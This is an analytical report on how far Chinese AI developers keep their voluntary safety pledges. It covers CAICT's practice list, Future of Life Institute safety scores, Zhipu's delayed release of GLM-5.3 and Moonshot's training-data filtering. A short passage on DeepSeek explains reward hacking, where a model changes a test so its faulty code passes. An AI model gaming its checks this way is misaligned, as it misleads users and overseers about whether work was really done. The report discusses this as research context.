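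Alibaba has described its safety methods at more length. In the spring of 2025 it published a report on alignment, red-teaming and content screening, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. The report gives outsiders some idea of how the company works, and they know less about MiniMax and 01.AI.

### The 43 practices

In March 2025, CAICT also began asking signatories for their practices, and that July it published the results with AIIA on a new website. The site had brief summaries of 43 common practices for carrying out the six commitments. Concordia AI called them "relatively generic" because they gave no detailed insight into what individual companies did.

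For example, an entry might say that companies red-team their models before release. That describes a common practice, but to judge whether it works, a reader would need to know which model the testers attacked, how often they succeeded, and what the company changed before launch. The companies knew of more specific documents, since CAICT had pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks.

CAICT may have had little choice but to keep its summary generic, because companies don't like to show competitors how they work, and the participants ranged from AI start-ups to phone makers. But a generic summary does nothing to bind a company, because nobody can tell that it has abandoned a practice without knowing exactly what it was doing before. CAICT's follow-up is still slight evidence that the pledge wasn't purely for show, since CAICT could have held a signing ceremony and never asked the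 companies anything again.

### How outsiders rate the companies

Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute grades AI developers about twice a year. The July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies in six domains. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on public documents and a company survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Scores run from 0 (an F) to 4 (an A). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the top three scores and the three companies that failed.

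| Company | Result, July 2026 | Answered the survey | Signed the Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Below the top three, above F | Yes | Yes |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Below the top three, above F | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | Below the top three, above F | No | No |
| xAI | F | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | No | No |
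| Mistral | F | No | Yes |

The top three are all American, but the Chinese companies Zhipu and Alibaba did better than xAI and the French company Mistral, both of which had signed in Seoul. Alibaba did so even though it had neither signed in Seoul nor answered the survey.

The index measures openness more than how dangerous a model is. The December 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), had 10 indicators for information sharing and four each for safety frameworks, existential safety and governance. A company that did good work in private and ignored the survey would get a poor grade. eWeek also notes that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

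Concordia AI tests models itself through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, its report for the first quarter of 2026, released on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety from loss of control stagnated. In August it said its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

These findings are compatible, because a model can become better at refusing harmful requests while its ability to cause harm grows faster. But the August results came after version 2.0 of the platform launched at WAIC on 19 July, so part of the rise may come from changes in the tests. The two headline findings are also about frontier AI in general, so they aren't evidence that Chinese companies are doing worse than foreign ones.

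CAICT's own tests are narrower. In July 2025 it released coding-focused evaluations of 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. A state-backed tester that only wanted to reassure foreigners would have had little reason to publish medium or high risk ratings for 11 of the 15 models.

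### Zhipu delays GLM-5.3

Zhipu began a staged release of GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It held back the weights, the files people need to run and modify the model themselves, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company planned to delay their release for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu had deliberately increased the security risk by training the model specifically to find vulnerabilities.

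Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying a delayed open release on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Concordia AI wrote its guidance on open models with Zhipu, so he isn't entirely independent, but the claim would be easy to disprove if it were wrong.

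The company explained the delay in English on X, a platform that China blocks. traeai, an AI news site, quotes the company as acknowledging "clear dual-use risks" and promising "a staged approach to release". *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026), a long launch-day report for Chinese readers, doesn't mention the delay. It does report that Zhipu and more than ten security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and that these were submitted to China's national vulnerability databases. This difference is what one would expect if the company stressed restraint to foreigners and usefulness to national security at home, though one article is weak evidence.

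The Chinese report also describes "red-teaming", in which Zhipu and its partners, including Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, attacked other people's code. This helps the owners of that code but doesn't test whether GLM-5.3 refuses to help a criminal, so the term could mislead a reader looking for safety tests.

Several other things could have prompted the delay, including export controls that the Chinese government was considering. According to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), officials had discussed these controls, which might cover open models, with AI companies by early July. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, also expected new rules. Its *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* suggested that the authorities might manage open models according to their risk. A company about to publish a model that was good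 at hacking therefore had good reason to look careful to its own government.

On 8 July CAISI, the US government's renamed AI safety institute, completed an assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2. It considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at its release. It put the model's cyber abilities at about the level of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. RANE goes further and says GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. On either account, foreign governments would have taken an interest in its successor.

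The delay was also good advertising, because a warning that a model is too dangerous to publish immediately supports the claim that it is powerful. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, slightly above 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether the model can exploit a flaw, its score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, which is a significant delay in this market. GLM-5.3 came 59 days after GLM-5.2, so the delay was nearly a quarter of the time between versions. But Zhipu announced the length of the delay at the start and published the weights once the two weeks of evaluation were over, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. A company that took its thresholds seriously would have made publication depend on the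 test results. The fixed date suggests that Zhipu mainly wanted to give defenders a head start, which is useful but less demanding than that.

### Moonshot weakens its own model

In October 2026 Moonshot went further, saying it had removed cyber-related data from the text and practice environments it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody has independently verified the results and that the new model still outperformed its predecessor.

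The weakened model fails about 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%, so an attacker could still use it for most of them. But filtering the training data has an advantage over a delay or a refusal mechanism because it still has an effect after the weights are public. To restore the lost ability, someone would have to train the model further, which takes more skill and money than removing a safeguard.

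Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is something like a threshold, but it rises when a competitor publishes a stronger model, and Moonshot can then publish a stronger model too without going against this aim.

A week before the announcement, the Chinese government proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and restricting the export of tools for finding vulnerabilities. Publishing weights makes a model available abroad, so Moonshot may have worried that the rules would apply to its model. It could hardly have filtered the data and trained the model within a week of seeing the draft, so the draft itself didn't cause the decision, but the discussions with companies in July might have. Moonshot may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers and governments, and the English reports of its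 decision would have helped with that whether or not foreigners were its main audience.

Moonshot provides the clearest case so far of a Chinese developer giving up some of a model's abilities for safety, yet it signed neither of the main pledges, the Seoul Commitments and the AIIA Commitments. A list of signatories therefore seems a poor guide to what companies do.

### ByteDance and DeepSeek

ByteDance's new department is much weaker evidence of a change. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) reported in August that the company had placed an "AI data and safety" unit at the top level of its organisation, alongside its AI research team, Seed, and its Chinese video app, Douyin. The unit's head is Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming.

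The ByteDance unit grew out of a data team from 2023. It reportedly finds, generates and cleans training data, sets standards and evaluates quality. This work can make a model safer, but a company would need to do it anyway to build a good model. TechNode took the story from the Chinese site IT Home, and there is no sign that ByteDance publicised the change abroad. An October headline in Concordia AI's newsletter refers to "Bytedance's new safety department", apparently the same unit. A foreign reader who saw only that headline would have imagined something closer to a team that tests for catastrophic risks.

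The same issue of the newsletter covers how DeepSeek mitigates reward hacking in AI agents. Reward hacking is when a model scores well in training without doing the task, for instance by changing a test so that its faulty code passes. Safety researchers worry about it because a model that learns to cheat in training might also deceive its users. But DeepSeek had a commercial reason to deal with it, because customers don't want an agent that only pretends to finish its work. The English headline reflects how Concordia AI classified the measures, and it isn't clear that DeepSeek itself presented them as safety work, at home or abroad.

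### The Western signatories

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published frameworks, as the Seoul text requires, but no Chinese signatory seems to have done so. In the December 2025 index, each of the three got a C+ for its framework, while the other five companies, three of them Chinese, got between D+ and F. On information sharing, the same three got grades from A- to C, and the rest got from C to D-.

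A company that has a framework may not keep to it. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. That is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to stop work on a model that is too risky, which made no exception for competition. In July, Axios described the retreat from safety pledges as a pattern among AI companies.

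Anthropic's change was visible because journalists could compare its new promise with the specific one it had published earlier. A Chinese company without a framework has no such promise to retreat from. Counting broken promises would therefore make Anthropic look worse than MiniMax, although Anthropic has told the public far more about what it does.

No company does well on the most serious risks. In December 2025 the reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D for existential safety and all the others an F. Existential safety was still the weakest category in July 2026, even though the institute credited companies with researching interpretability and monitoring models' written reasoning.

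The largest difference in conduct may be how long the restrictions last. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models best at exploiting security flaws, and can withdraw access later. Zhipu's restrictions lasted two weeks, largely because it publishes its models. Graham Webster observed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that people had been predicting an end to open Chinese models since January 2025, and that the releases had kept coming.

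### Do the companies lack money or staff?

A shortage of resources explains little about what the large companies have done. The Shanghai AI Lab's first round of tests cost perhaps $19,000 per model. At that price, testing all 857 models in the SemiAnalysis sample would cost about $16 million, or less than $2 million for each of the nine companies over almost six years. Separate tests would cost more because each company would need its own team, but Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could easily pay for them. A framework would cost even less, and Chinese companies have been able to adapt the lab's version since July 2025.

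The explanation is more plausible for start-ups. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs have learned to manage their shortage of computing power, but that adapting models to Chinese chips takes engineering time. A small company might reasonably feel that it can't spare an engineer to test whether a model deceives its users. But xAI and Mistral also got an F without depending on Chinese chips, so a company can have a poor record without a chip shortage.

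### Is the work done but not published?

SemiAnalysis acknowledged that companies might have tested models privately, and companies don't normally publish the evaluations that Chinese rules on generative AI require. But Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* points out that a substantial part of those evaluations concerns the Party's definition of safety. When CAICT and the payments company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 model, they found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories and called this a new kind of content risk. A company could pass many such tests without learning whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

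More relevant testing may follow. In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its safety benchmark, which added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. If companies take these tests and CAICT publishes each company's results, outsiders will be able to see how much work the companies had been doing in private.

Unpublished work can't account for the missing frameworks, because the Seoul signatories promised to publish them. It's also unclear why a company that had done well in serious safety tests would hide results that might reassure foreign customers.

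### Were the pledges only for show?

That last point is also a problem for the signalling explanation. A company that signed pledges mainly to impress foreigners would also want to take easy, visible steps, such as publishing a framework in English, releasing flattering test results with each model and answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. But DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the survey, and SemiAnalysis found almost no test results at launch.

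The foreigners most likely to have heard of the AIIA Commitments are specialists, who check whether companies keep them. Signing alone is therefore unlikely to satisfy them, though it may be enough for ordinary customers, few of whom check. The case that a company was addressing foreigners is stronger for Zhipu, which signed in Seoul, answered the survey and used X to explain its delay. Zhipu also has the clearest recent example of restraint among the seven companies, so an interest in foreign opinion may have improved its conduct.

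### Does anyone make them comply?

Weak enforcement fits most of the record. There is no known penalty for breaking either pledge, and CAICT has only a generic list of practices to check companies against. By contrast, companies must comply with state-required tests, such as those for politically sensitive content, to offer their services. Western companies' retreats from their promises also suggest that voluntary pledges, in China or elsewhere, don't last long when competition makes them hard to keep.

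The two clearest changes of 2026 partly support this explanation. Zhipu and Moonshot both restricted hacking abilities, the area where Chinese officials were proposing controls, and there is no similar example for biological weapons or loss of control. But models had also become much better at hacking by then, so a sincerely worried company would probably have started there too. Moonshot's decision is harder to explain by enforcement alone than Zhipu's. The company made its model worse at something customers might pay for, though no pledge required it and the export rules were still a draft open for public comment.
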